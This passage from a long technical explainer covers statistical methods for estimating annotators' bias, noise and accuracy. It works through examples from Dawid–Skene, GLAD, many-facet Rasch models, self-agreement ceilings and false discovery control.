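The simulations leave out the conditions most likely to cause trouble. The true answers depend only on the recorded features, so the annotators have no relevant information that the model lacks. The simulated annotators make random errors only when judging men, and all make them at the same rate, so a reversal like the one between reviewers A and B could not occur. The results show that MDBA tolerates a model of the wrong form, but they provide little evidence of how it would handle careless annotators.

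### When selection rates rank annotators just as well

In the earlier version, Dong and colleagues aimed only to rank annotators by bias. They used the same four datasets with 400 gold-standard cases per group, and measured success by the rank correlation between estimated and true bias, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The table gives the range over eight settings.

| Annotators' bias | MBA | Selection rates |
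|---|---|---|
| Shifted threshold | 0.77 to 0.98 | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Wrong ordering | 0.84 to 0.98 | 0.04 to 0.48 |

When annotators only shifted a threshold, selection rates gave the better ranking in six of the eight settings and were almost as good in the other two. This is because an annotator who sets a higher bar for women accepts fewer of them, so the difference in selection rates grows with the true gap. The difference is much smaller than the true gap, but that doesn't affect the ranking.

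This qualifies the final paper's conclusion that MDBA always outperforms selection rates. The final paper measures only the size of the error and reports no rank correlations. Even by that measure, selection rates might have done better with a simple correction. If false-positive rates are equal and the same share of each group is qualified, dividing the difference in selection rates by that share gives the true gap. The analyst can estimate the share from the gold-standard labels, but neither version of the paper tests this correction.

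When annotators accepted the wrong women, selection rates were nearly useless, because the simulation was designed so that every annotator accepted the same share of each group. MBA still ranked the annotators well, but it underestimated their biases. One likely reason is that each model only partly learned how its annotator misused the feature. The earlier version also did not divide the estimated gaps by c, since that doesn't affect a ranking.

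An auditor usually won't know in advance which kind of bias the annotators have, so it makes sense to compute both rankings. If the two rankings agree, the annotators probably differ mainly in how high a bar they set for each group. If an annotator looks unbiased by selection rates but has a large gap on the gold-standard cases, the auditor should read that annotator's files to see which members of the group they accept.

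If the annotators are still available, the auditor can also ask a few of them to label the gold-standard cases. Their actual labels give a direct estimate of each person's gap, and comparing those labels with the models' predictions shows how far to trust the estimates for the other annotators.

### Estimating overall accuracy

Related methods estimate how often an annotator is right, without comparing groups. Tomer Geva and Maytal Saar-Tsechansky published one in 2021, in *Who Is a Better Decision Maker?*, that ranks annotators without any gold-standard labels. It also trains one model per annotator. To score a person, it lets the other annotators' models vote on each of that person's cases, weighting each vote by the model's predicted probability. The score is

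(total confidence on cases where the person agrees with the vote)/(total confidence on all the person's cases)

Suppose a physician agrees with the vote on eight cases where the models' average confidence is 0.9, and disagrees on two where it is 0.6. The score is 7.2/(7.2 + 1.2), or 0.86. This is higher than the simple agreement rate of 0.80 because the disagreements count for less when the models' average confidence is lower.

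This lets physicians "vote" on patients they never saw, but like any majority vote, it can penalise an accurate physician if most of the others share a bias. MDBA avoids this because its standard comes from outside the panel.

The score also isn't an accuracy. A score of 0.86 doesn't mean that the physician is right 86% of the time. Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva (2021), in *A Machine Learning Framework Towards Transparency in Experts’ Decision Quality*, use gold-standard labels to convert one into the other:

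1. Pool the gold-standard cases from all annotators.
2. Create artificial annotators with known accuracies from 50% to 100% by flipping a chosen share of the correct labels at random.
3. Compute every artificial annotator's score and fit a straight line that predicts accuracy from the score.
4. Use the line to estimate each real annotator's accuracy.

A much simpler estimate is the share of an annotator's own gold-standard cases that the annotator got right. It is unreliable with five cases but hard to improve on with 100. The full method, MDE-HYB, tests both estimates on further artificial annotators. It uses whichever is clearly more accurate, or a weighted average if neither is.

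Unlike the work on MDBA, this study includes real people. The researchers recruited 40 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing website, and asked each to label 200 food reviews as positive or negative. No two workers saw the same review. The table gives the average absolute error in estimated accuracy from the 2021 preprint. *Management Science* published the study in 2025.

| Gold-standard labels per worker | MDE-HYB | Share correct on own gold-standard cases | Agreement with one model trained on all gold-standard labels |
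|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.096 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.068 | 0.060 |
| 20 | 0.038 | 0.046 | 0.057 |
| 30 | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.054 |
| 50 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.031 |

MDE-HYB helped most when gold-standard labels were scarce. With 20 per worker, it was as accurate as the simple share with 30, so it saved about ten labels per worker. By 25 labels, its advantage over the simple share was no longer statistically significant. With only five labels per worker, it was barely better than agreement with a single model trained on all 200 gold-standard labels.

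With five gold-standard labels per annotator, MDE-HYB also helped less with real workers than in simulations, reducing the error of the simple share by 37% compared with 48% to 88% for simulated annotators. Dong and colleagues point out that 200 labels per worker is little data for training a model. Another possible reason is that simulated errors fall at random, while real workers probably make more mistakes on ambiguous reviews. MDBA's benefit could well shrink in the same way, so its errors may be higher with real workers than in simulations.

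The researchers simulated one kind of shared error by making every annotator 20 percentage points more likely to err on cases with an unusually high value of some feature. MDE-HYB still matched or outperformed the alternatives. The researchers also tested a variant for gold-standard cases that no annotator had judged, as in MDBA, with similar success.

An accuracy estimate cannot replace a bias estimate. A physician who is right about 80% of men and 80% of women has the same overall accuracy as one who is right about 90% of men and 70% of women, if both see equal numbers of men and women. An analyst could run MDE-HYB separately for each group, but would then need enough gold-standard labels in both. Each accuracy estimate would also combine false positives with false negatives, so the comparison could still miss a gap in true-positive rates.

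### When annotators change between evaluation rounds

Companies that repeatedly evaluate AI models often have gold-standard labels from earlier rounds but none for the current one, and only some of the earlier annotators may return. *HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates each annotator's true-positive and true-negative rates from the earlier rounds, then uses them to weight that annotator's labels in the new round.

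HERO was tested on data from a technology company that checks computer-generated 3D objects for defects. Seven ordinary annotators had rates of agreement with the expert that ranged from less than 40% to more than 80%. About 24% of the objects were defective according to the gold-standard labels. A majority vote estimated 11%, and HERO estimated 29%. The Dawid–Skene method, a standard 1979 technique that estimates the true answers and the annotators' error rates together, estimated 12% when it used only the current labels.

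HERO estimates annotators' error rates in order to estimate the quality of an AI model. But an analyst could estimate each annotator's true-positive rate separately for two kinds of case, such as complaints written in standard English and complaints written in a dialect. The difference between the two rates would be a true-positive-rate gap, which the analyst could calculate without modeling how labels depend on the features of cases.

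Like HERO, this extension would assume that annotators keep the same error rates from round to round, even if the task changes. It would also assume that annotators' labels are independent of one another given the true answer. Annotators who share a bias against the dialect could violate the second assumption, because they would tend to make mistakes on the same complaints. Gold-standard labels for some of the earlier complaints help expose these shared mistakes, but the method also learns from earlier complaints without gold-standard labels, where it can treat a shared mistake as the true answer.

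## Separating bias from random inconsistency and sampling error

Suppose the schoolteacher's model matches 78% of her pass/fail decisions on unseen essays. The mismatches on the other 22% could have four causes. She may have made some decisions on a whim and would decide differently if she saw the same essays again. The analyst may have had too few of her labels to estimate the weights well. The model may have the wrong form. For example, a simple weighted sum can't represent her decisions if she penalises length only in weak essays. Or she may respond to something that isn't in the model's inputs, such as handwriting.

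Only the first of these causes is noise, but most statistical models combine all four in one error term. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* (Sundh, Millroth and colleagues, 2025) compares this term to a blank cheque that covers whatever variation is left over. An analyst who treats the whole 22% as noise will underestimate how systematic the teacher is.

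### Labelling the same cases twice

The analyst can measure noise by asking the teacher to mark some essays again. Suppose she follows a fixed rule but flips each label independently with probability e. Her two labels for an essay agree if she follows the rule both times or flips both times, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1))/2

Suppose an annotator gives each essay one of two labels, then labels the same essays again, and her two passes agree on 82% of them. If she randomly departs from her own rule at the same rate e in each pass, and these errors are independent, then e = (1 − √(2 × 0.82 − 1))/2 = 0.10. A model that reproduced her rule perfectly would therefore match only 90% of her labels. The actual model matches 78%, which leaves a gap of 12 percentage points that her random errors do not explain.

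The ceiling is 90% rather than 82% because the second pass also contains slips, so her rule predicts her labels better than her earlier labels do.

To divide the 12 points among their possible causes, the analyst can refit the model on a quarter, half and all of the annotator's labels. If accuracy on unseen essays is still rising, more labels would help. If it has levelled off, the analyst can try a more flexible model. If that doesn't help, missing information becomes the most likely explanation.

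In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) applied the same formula to toxicity labels on comments. They estimated from repeated questions that annotators departed from their usual answer 12.2% of the time. A model that predicted each annotator's labels from patterns across annotators was wrong on 22.2% of unseen labels. Noise therefore doesn't explain about ten percentage points of the model's error rate, a gap they attributed partly to annotators who had rated very few comments.

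The ceiling is itself an estimate. If the teacher repeats 100 essays, an observed agreement of 82% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74.5% to 89.5%, which puts the ceiling anywhere from 85% to 94%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) handles this uncertainty by accepting a claim that a classifier reaches a given share of the ceiling only if the claim holds at the conservative end of the intervals.

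### When the formula gives the wrong ceiling

If the teacher remembers her first answers, she will look more consistent than she is. Suppose she slips on 10% of labels but remembers half of the essays and repeats her earlier decisions on those. Her agreement with herself rises from 82% to 91%, and the formula then gives a slip rate of 4.7% and a ceiling of 95%.

Slips that occur mostly on hard cases have a similar effect. Suppose she never slips on 80% of essays and in effect tosses a coin on the other 20%. No model can match more than 90% of her labels. Her two passes agree on 90% of essays, but for that level of agreement the formula gives a ceiling of about 95%. Whenever the slip rate varies between cases, the formula underestimates the average rate. Gordon and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping comments by how much annotators disagree about them and estimating a separate rate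 for each group.

In both examples, the analyst would blame the model for errors that come from the teacher's noise. A change in her standards has the opposite effect. If she became stricter between the two rounds of labeling, some labels will differ even though she followed her rule both times, and the analyst would mistake those differences for noise. Comparing her pass rates in the two rounds can reveal such a shift.

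A longer interval between repeats gives annotators more time to forget their earlier labels, but their standards also have more time to change. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in an archive of language research reported annotators' agreement with themselves. Most repeated the cases within the same session. Two compared different intervals, one from a few minutes to a few days and the other from a week to a month, and both found that consistency fell as the interval grew.

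Changing how a case looks can also make it harder to remember. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes annotators who compared pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again much later in reverse order. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. If raters choose the better of two answers, an analyst should also repeat some pairs in the original order. Otherwise a rater who always picks the first answer will look inconsistent, even though the habit is very stable.

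*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that giving annotators the same case more than once is a cheap check because it needs no expert. But this measures only consistency. It would miss the bias of a teacher who fails every short essay, because she would give a repeated essay the same grade each time.

### How often annotators repeat their own labels

In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners about seven months after an initial test. Each examiner compared 25 pairs of fingerprints without knowing that they had judged those pairs before. They repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger and 90.1% of their decisions that the prints came from different fingers. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive".

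Examiners changed their decisions more often when they had rated the comparison as difficult. They repeated 92% of same-finger decisions rated easy or moderate, but only 69% of those rated difficult. For different-finger decisions, the figures were 88% and 70%. Using a single rate of inconsistency for each examiner would therefore give a misleading ceiling on how well a model can predict that examiner's decisions.

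Waiting longer before showing examiners the same prints again seems to have had little effect on their consistency. When they judged whether a print was clear enough to identify someone, they repeated 92.2% of their decisions within the initial test, typically after about a week, and 89.7% after seven months.

The study also retested examiners on 226 comparisons in which they had wrongly decided that two matching prints came from different fingers. Examiners repeated 30% of these errors, so most were not stable habits. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have made the same error 19% of the time, which suggests that some pairs were misleading. The 11-point difference between these rates fits their finding that some examiners were much more prone to this error than others.

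Crowd workers can be inconsistent with their own earlier labels. Abercrombie and colleagues asked 16 of them to label 50 texts in each of four tasks and to relabel them two weeks later. Workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, while two different workers agreed 66.7% of the time. The researchers had picked texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so consistency on ordinary texts would probably be higher.

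Much of the disagreement between people may be noise. When marking texts as offensive or not, workers agreed with themselves 74.4% of the time and with each other 68.3% of the time. If every worker slips at the same rate on every text, that rate is 15%, and two workers with identical rules would agree only 74.4% of the time. Under the same assumption, the observed 68.3% agreement implies that two workers' rules match on about seven texts in eight.

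An annotator's slips may also affect several neighbouring items at once. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, studied one expert who, three times over several months, divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the plot. Her agreement with herself on the labels was low (kappa 0.17 to 0.29). In two of the myths, she often started the same label one step earlier or later than before. One expert is weak evidence about annotators in general, but the example shows how one changed decision can alter the labels of many neighbouring lines.

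### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word more broadly, for unwanted variability in judgments that should be identical. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article for cancer specialists, sets out their formulas:

mean squared error = bias² + system noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

In these formulas, bias is the average error across all judgments. *Level noise* is the spread between judges' averages, as when one teacher marks more generously than another. *Pattern noise* is the remaining variation in how judges treat particular cases. Part of it is *occasion noise*, which comes from passing influences such as fatigue.

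Suppose two teachers each mark a long essay and a short one, then mark both again.

| | Long essay | Short essay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A, first pass | 69 | 57 | 63 |
| Teacher A, second pass | 65 | 61 | 63 |
| Teacher B, first pass | 51 | 63 | 57 |
| Teacher B, second pass | 55 | 59 | 57 |

Each essay's average mark is 60. Teacher A is 3 points above this on average and teacher B is 3 points below, so the squared level noise is 9. With that difference removed, A's average mark is 4 points above 60 for the long essay and 4 points below for the short one, and B's are the reverse. This stable preference contributes 16. Each mark is also 2 points away from the same teacher's average for that essay, so the squared occasion noise is 4. The total is 29, the average squared distance of the eight marks from 60.

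Level noise and the stable part of pattern noise are both tendencies, so only occasion noise is noise in the narrower sense.

One pass is not enough to separate the stable preference from occasion noise. An analyst would estimate the squared pattern noise at 36 from the first pass alone and at 4 from the second alone. The correct value, including occasion noise, is 20.

Large estimates of noise can therefore include a lot of systematic behaviour. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating is related to actual performance and that the rest is noise. Some of that noise comes from raters who are always generous or who respond in their own way to particular people. A model of each rater could learn these habits if they are stable.

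*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) applied the book's framework to labels used for testing AI systems. It measured level noise as the standard deviation of annotators' average labels. It measured pattern noise differently from the book, as the standard deviation, across questions, of how much the labels for each question vary. This measure would be zero if annotators disagreed strongly but equally about every question. Each annotator labelled each question only once, so the audit could not isolate occasion noise.

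Inconsistency can produce bias if it is greater for one group. Suppose a reviewer's rule accepts every qualified applicant, but the reviewer makes random errors on 5% of applicants in group A and 20% in group B. The labels then have a true-positive-rate gap of 0.15, even though the rule has none. An analyst should therefore measure self-agreement separately for each group. If the error rate is the same in both groups, the errors instead shrink any gap in the rule, which can change the ranking of annotators.

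### Sampling error in an estimated gap

Even a perfectly consistent annotator can appear biased if the analyst has too few cases. Suppose a reviewer accepts 80% of qualified applicants in both groups, and the analyst checks 50 qualified applicants from each. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.8 × 0.2/50 + 0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.08

An estimate falls more than two standard errors from the true value about 5% of the time. In an audit of 100 unbiased reviewers, about five will therefore show a gap larger than 0.16 in either direction.

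The most extreme result is even more misleading. If each reviewer is scored on different applicants, the largest gap among 100 unbiased reviewers has about an even chance of exceeding 0.22. An auditor who singles out the reviewer with the largest gap would need to see a gap of about 0.28 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Halving the standard error to 0.04 takes four times as many cases, or 200 qualified applicants per group. If 20% of applicants are qualified, that means 1,000 gold-standard labels per group.

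### Refitting on resampled data

The calculation above assumes that the analyst has the reviewer's own decisions on the gold-standard cases. When a model supplies them instead, the estimate also depends on which past decisions the analyst used to fit the model. *Bootstrapping* measures both sources of error:

1. Draw a new training set of the same size at random from the reviewer's past cases, allowing repeats.
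2. Refit the model and readjust its thresholds.
3. Draw a new set of gold-standard cases in the same way and calculate the gap.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

Resampling only the gold-standard cases would make the estimate look too precise. If those cases contribute a standard error of 0.08 and refitting contributes 0.06, the combined standard error is √(0.08² + 0.06²) = 0.10.

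If a reviewer's random mistakes occur in clusters, the analyst should resample whole sessions or documents instead of single labels. Bootstrapping also can't detect an error that recurs in every refit. If the model lacks an important feature, or partial pooling pulls a reviewer's estimate toward the average, all 1,000 bootstrap estimates may be wrong in the same direction.

### Shuffling annotators' names

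An analyst can test whether annotators differ at all by comparing the real results with results from data in which the annotators' names have been shuffled. If several people labelled each case, the analyst randomly swaps their names within each case, refits every model and records how much the gaps vary between annotators. Repeating this many times gives a *null distribution*, the range of results to expect if all the annotators followed the same rule.

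If the observed gaps have a standard deviation of 0.11 and the shuffled gaps have a standard deviation of 0.08, the standard deviation of the true gaps is about √(0.11² − 0.08²) = 0.075, and chance accounts for more than half of the observed variance.

When each case has only one label, the analyst has to shuffle the annotators' names across cases. This works only if the annotators received their cases at random. Otherwise the shuffle also removes differences between their caseloads, and the analyst may mistake those differences for systematic bias.

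Shuffling reviewers' names can't reveal a bias that everyone shares, because the shuffled data contain it too. To test whether one reviewer treats two groups differently, the analyst can instead shuffle the group labels among the truly positive cases that the reviewer judged, then recalculate the gap between the groups. The share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one is the test's *p-value*.

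### Controlling false discoveries

Suppose 90 of 100 reviewers are unbiased and the other ten have a true gap of 0.30. With a standard error of 0.08, a cutoff of 0.16 flags nearly all of the biased reviewers, but also about four unbiased ones. Roughly 30% of the flagged reviewers are therefore unbiased. The expected value of this share is the *false discovery rate*.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (1995) keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged reviewers who are flagged wrongly, below a chosen limit. For 100 reviewers and a limit of 10%, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.001, the second with 0.002, and so on. The analyst then finds the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold and flags that reviewer and everyone before them. The standard guarantee assumes independent tests, and the tests may well not be independent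 when the analyst scores every model on the same gold-standard cases.

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, applied the idea to position bias. Their annotators chose between an item on the left and an item on the right. Each annotator has a position term γ, as in the earlier model of raters who compare AI answers, and here it measures a preference for the left. But the items' scores are the same for all annotators, and Xu and colleagues assumed that γ is zero for most people.

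To decide which annotators' γ really differed from zero, they used *knockoffs*. For each annotator, they built an artificial variable that had no effect on the choices but was correlated with the other variables in the same way as the annotator's real position term. They then fitted the real and artificial terms together under a penalty strong enough to hold them all at zero, and gradually relaxed it. For an unbiased annotator, the real and artificial terms are equally likely to become nonzero first. The number of artificial terms that come first therefore estimates how many unbiased annotators the method has flagged. If 20 real terms and two artificial ones pass a cutoff, about 10% of the flagged annotators are probably unbiased.

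Xu and colleagues tested the method on 150 simulated annotators, 50 of whom had a position bias. With the false discovery rate limited to 10%, the method found an average of 48 to 50 of the biased annotators, and the actual rate was 10% to 13%. The rate can exceed the limit slightly because this version of the method only guarantees the limit for a modified form of the rate. A stricter version controls the false discovery rate itself.

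On real data, the method flagged 17 of 94 people who judged which of two faces was older, 6 of 346 who compared the difficulty of texts and 36 of 340 who compared universities. No one knows which of them were truly biased, but many had clicked almost entirely on one side. In a fourth dataset, on image quality, every flagged annotator who always chose the same side chose the left. Xu and colleagues traced this to the website, which had selected the left button by default.

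The method gives different results from counting clicks. Two people in the text comparison chose the left side six times out of six, but the method flagged only one of them. The flagged person's choices agreed with the overall ranking three times out of six. The other person's agreed five times, so the better answer was probably just on the left in most of their comparisons.

A limit on false discoveries applies to the list of flagged annotators as a whole and provides little information about any one of them. In the university comparison, one flagged annotator had made 577 choices, 324 of them for the right side, while another had made only one choice.

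## Separating bias from the difficulty of the cases

Suppose the schoolteacher's model gives an essay a 0.5 probability of a pass. The essay may be so hard to judge that any group of teachers would split over it. The teacher may be undecided about essays of this kind, even though her colleagues find them easy to judge. Or the model may have been trained on too few similar essays to predict her decision.

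Refitting the model on resampled data helps to check the last explanation. If the refitted models give anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the analyst has too few labels. If they all give about 0.5, the teacher has probably passed about half of the essays with similar values on the model's features. Asking her to mark the essay again can show whether she is undecided. But neither check shows whether other teachers would hesitate too. Case difficulty is about annotators in general, so the analyst needs other people's labels on the same cases to measure it.

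An analyst who ignores difficulty can mistake it for bias. Suppose applications from group B contain less information, so that every reviewer recognises 85% of qualified applicants in group A and 65% in group B. An analyst who audited one reviewer would find a true-positive-rate gap of 0.20. The analyst would have to compare that reviewer with others on the same applications to see that they all have the same gap.

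### Error tables without true answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each annotator's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. Their example was the errors that enter a patient's record. Each annotator has a table with the probability of every label for every true answer. For pass/fail marks, two numbers per teacher are enough:

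| Teacher | Share of good essays passed | Share of bad essays passed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The method alternates between two steps. The first uses the current tables to estimate the probability that each essay is good. Suppose half of all essays are good, and A and C pass an essay that B fails. The probabilities of this combination are

good essay: 0.5 × 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.054

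bad essay: 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.036

so the essay is good with probability 0.054/(0.054 + 0.036) = 0.60. Multiplying the teachers' probabilities assumes that they make their mistakes independently. The same calculation for three more essays gives:

| Essay | A | B | C | Probability that it is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | fail | pass | 0.60 |
| 2 | pass | pass | fail | 0.96 |
| 3 | fail | pass | fail | 0.40 |
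| 4 | fail | fail | pass | 0.04 |

The second step updates the tables, counting essay 1 as 0.60 of a good essay and 0.40 of a bad one. The four essays add up to 2.00 good ones, and A passed 0.60 + 0.96 = 1.56 of those, so A's new pass rate for good essays is 0.78. A also passed 0.40 + 0.04 = 0.44 of the 2.00 bad ones, a rate of 0.22. The method updates B and C in the same way, re-estimates the share of good essays and returns to the first step. It usually starts from the majority vote and stops when the numbers barely change.

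*A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) points out that these tables show how an annotator treats each true label, but not how difficult the cases are. An annotator with harder cases will therefore look worse. Suppose two reviewers are both right about 95% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones. If 90% of the first reviewer's cases are easy, that reviewer is right 92% of the time. If only half of the second reviewer's cases are easy, that reviewer is right 80% of the time. The tables would show a large difference between the two reviewers, even though they are equally accurate on cases of the same difficulty.

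Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, use the same kind of table to rank AI systems. They score each answer by its expected quality given all the ratings, rather than by its most likely label. In the MT-Bench benchmark, 65 annotators compared answers from six language models. When the rankings were recalculated with random subsets of these annotators, a model's rank had an average standard deviation of 0.20 places with their method, 0.22 with Dawid and Skene's most likely labels, and 0.26 with majority vote. On a medical dataset with two annotators and 39 answers, their method was less stable than majority vote (0.59 against 0.50).

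Bonagiri and colleagues' model has no term for item difficulty, although they write that the tables separate it from annotator reliability. Their simulations suggest that this omission matters. The mean squared error of their scores was 45% lower than that of majority vote when no items were hard, but only 10% lower when a fifth of the items were hard.

### Ability and easiness

The first widely used model to estimate difficulty as well was GLAD, from 2009. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, set the probability that an annotator labels a case correctly to

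P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−αβ))

where α is the annotator's ability and β, which is always positive, is the easiness of the case. An annotator with α = 0 is right half the time. A negative α describes someone who can tell the two classes apart but reverses the labels, perhaps after misreading the instructions. GLAD estimates the true labels, abilities and easiness together, with the same alternation between two steps.

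Whitehill and colleagues tested whether difficulty matters by simulating 50 annotators and 1,000 images, half of them hard. Every annotator labelled the easy images correctly. On the hard ones, good annotators were right 95% of the time and weak ones 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to weak annotators as 25 to 1, but with that ratio a majority vote would almost never be wrong. The results fit the reverse ratio, about two good annotators and 48 weak ones.

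Dawid and Skene's method does worse here because it averages each annotator's accuracy over easy and hard images. The weak annotators are right 77% of the time overall and the good ones 97.5%. If an annotator's vote counts in proportion to the log-odds of being right, a good annotator's vote has three times the weight of a weak one's. On the hard images, a good annotator's vote should have 18 times the weight.

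GLAD also helped with real labels, though by less. Crowd workers judged whether smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 125 photographs, and the majority vote matched them on 115.

GLAD's main drawback for an audit is that its ability parameter, α, doesn't show which way an annotator errs. A teacher who passes too many bad essays can have the same α as one who fails too many good ones. GLAD also can't represent misleading cases that competent people usually get wrong. As a case gets harder, the accuracy of everyone with a positive α falls towards 50% but never below it.

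Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, recommend the standard models of educational testing instead. The simplest sets the log-odds of a correct label to the annotator's ability minus the case's difficulty, so accuracy can fall below 50% when difficulty exceeds ability. They fitted these models to six datasets, with and without the true answers. The two sets of estimates were highly correlated on most datasets, but agreement tended to be lower for models with more parameters.

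Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, model both the difficulty of each case and the direction of each annotator's bias. Each annotator has one ability for positive cases and another for negative ones, and the model subtracts the difficulty of the case from the relevant ability. If all cases are equally difficult, the model reduces to Dawid and Skene's. Other terms describe how sharply a case separates good annotators from poor ones and how easily people can guess the answer.

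Han and colleagues compared versions of the model on about 4,000 dental X-rays that five dentists had checked for decay, and on about 3,000 sentence pairs labelled by nearly 200 crowd workers. The best version on both datasets included difficulty, sharpness and separate abilities for positive and negative cases, though no version fitted the crowd workers' ratings well. Dawid and Skene's model predicted too many split votes, as expected if some cases are so easy that everyone agrees, because a fixed error rate spreads mistakes evenly over all cases. Models with difficulty but only one ability per annotator also predicted the labels worse, so an analyst who adds difficulty should still give each annotator separate abilities for positive and negative cases.

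### Severity models

Educational testers often need to compare examiners who mark on a scale. Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, describe the usual tool, the *many-facet Rasch model*:

log-odds of mark k rather than k − 1 = B − D − C − Fₖ

B is the quality of the work, D is the difficulty of the task, C is the examiner's severity and Fₖ is the extra difficulty of reaching mark k. Difficulty here means that high marks are hard to earn, as with a demanding essay topic, not that examiners are likely to err.

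Suppose an essay has B = 1.0, the topic has D = 0.2 and F = 0. If an examiner has a severity of 0.5, the log-odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring marks are 0.3, which is a probability of 0.57. If the examiner's severity is −0.5, the probability is 0.79.

The direction of the severity scale varies between studies. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the model to hate speech, a more severe rater is less likely to call a comment hateful, whereas in *VetScore* (2026), where students and practitioners rated how harmful claims about animal health could be, a more severe annotator is more sensitive to harm. The annotators in *VetScore* used quite different thresholds, and the paper attributes their disagreements to these stable differences rather than to inconsistent scoring.

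Most severity models give each rater the same severity for every subject, an assumption that *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls potentially unrealistic. A single severity, like a random intercept, cannot show that a teacher favours long essays. An analyst can add a separate severity for each kind of essay, but must first think to group the essays by length.

### What the labels cannot determine

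GLAD predicts an annotator's accuracy on a case from the product of the annotator's ability, α, and the case's easiness, β. The accuracy is therefore 0.88 both when α = 1 and β = 2 and when α = 2 and β = 1. Doubling every ability and halving every easiness leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the labels alone cannot determine the scale of either quantity. Whitehill and colleagues set the scale with prior distributions for both. Ratios are easier to recover. If two annotators have accuracies of 0.88 and 0.73 on equally easy cases, the products αβ are 2 and 1, so the first annotator has twice the ability of the second whatever the value of β.

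GLAD also predicts the same annotator labels if we reverse every true label and the sign of every ability. Wullschleger and colleagues deal with a similar problem by starting from the majority vote. Han and colleagues require every annotator to give positive labels more often to truly positive cases than to negative ones. Both remedies are reasonable for ordinary panels but, like a majority vote, can fail when most of a panel shares a strong bias.

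In additive models, the trouble arises when annotators share no cases. Suppose teacher A passes 70% of one class's essays and teacher B passes 50% of another's. Take the log-odds of a pass to be quality minus severity, and treat the essays in each class as equally good. Two explanations then fit perfectly:

| | Severity of A | Severity of B | Quality of A's essays | Quality of B's essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
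| B is stricter | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| B's essays are worse | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |

Any mixture of B's severity and the quality of B's essays explains the scores equally well, because adding the same amount to both leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Collecting more essays of the same kind does not help separate the two.

If A and B both mark some of the same essays, the quality of those essays cancels out, and the difference between the two teachers' marks measures the difference in their severity. A and B can also be connected through a third teacher who shares some essays with each of them. Without any such link, the data fall into *disconnected subsets*. Winsteps is software that fits these models, and its help page *Subset connectedness* explains that comparisons within a subset remain valid. Comparisons between subsets are ambiguous.

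Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, warns that this can happen by accident. An examination board may plan for examiners to change partners at every session, but the pairs may stay together. Linacre therefore advises analysing the first marks as they arrive, while the board can still arrange more overlap.

Random assignment is the other remedy. It gives A's and B's essays the same expected quality, though the actual sets will still differ somewhat by chance. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale and each teacher marks 50 essays, the difference in average quality between the two sets has a standard error of √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. With 200 essays each, the standard error is 0.1. Having both teachers mark the same essays removes this source of error.

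Even when annotators label the same cases, it can be impossible to estimate how far apart two groups of cases, or two annotators, are. Linacre describes Olympic skating scores from nine judges who all marked the same 80 performances. No judge gave any of the top five less than 58 points or any of the others more than 58. The model could therefore place the top five above the rest but could not estimate by how much. Similarly, if A passes every shared essay and B fails every one, the labels show that A is more lenient but not by how much.

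Per-annotator models can compare people who labeled different cases, because each model predicts a person's labels from the features of a case. If teachers A and B graded different essays, an analyst can run both models on the same essays and compare the predicted grades, provided the features capture quality. Any difference in quality between the two sets of essays that the features miss will still look like a difference in the teachers' severity.

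### What a per-annotator model adds

| Model | Estimates for each annotator | Estimates for each case |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene | Error rates for each true label | True label |
| GLAD | One ability | True label and easiness |
| Han and colleagues | Abilities for positive and negative cases | True label, difficulty and related terms |
| Many-facet Rasch | One severity | Quality |
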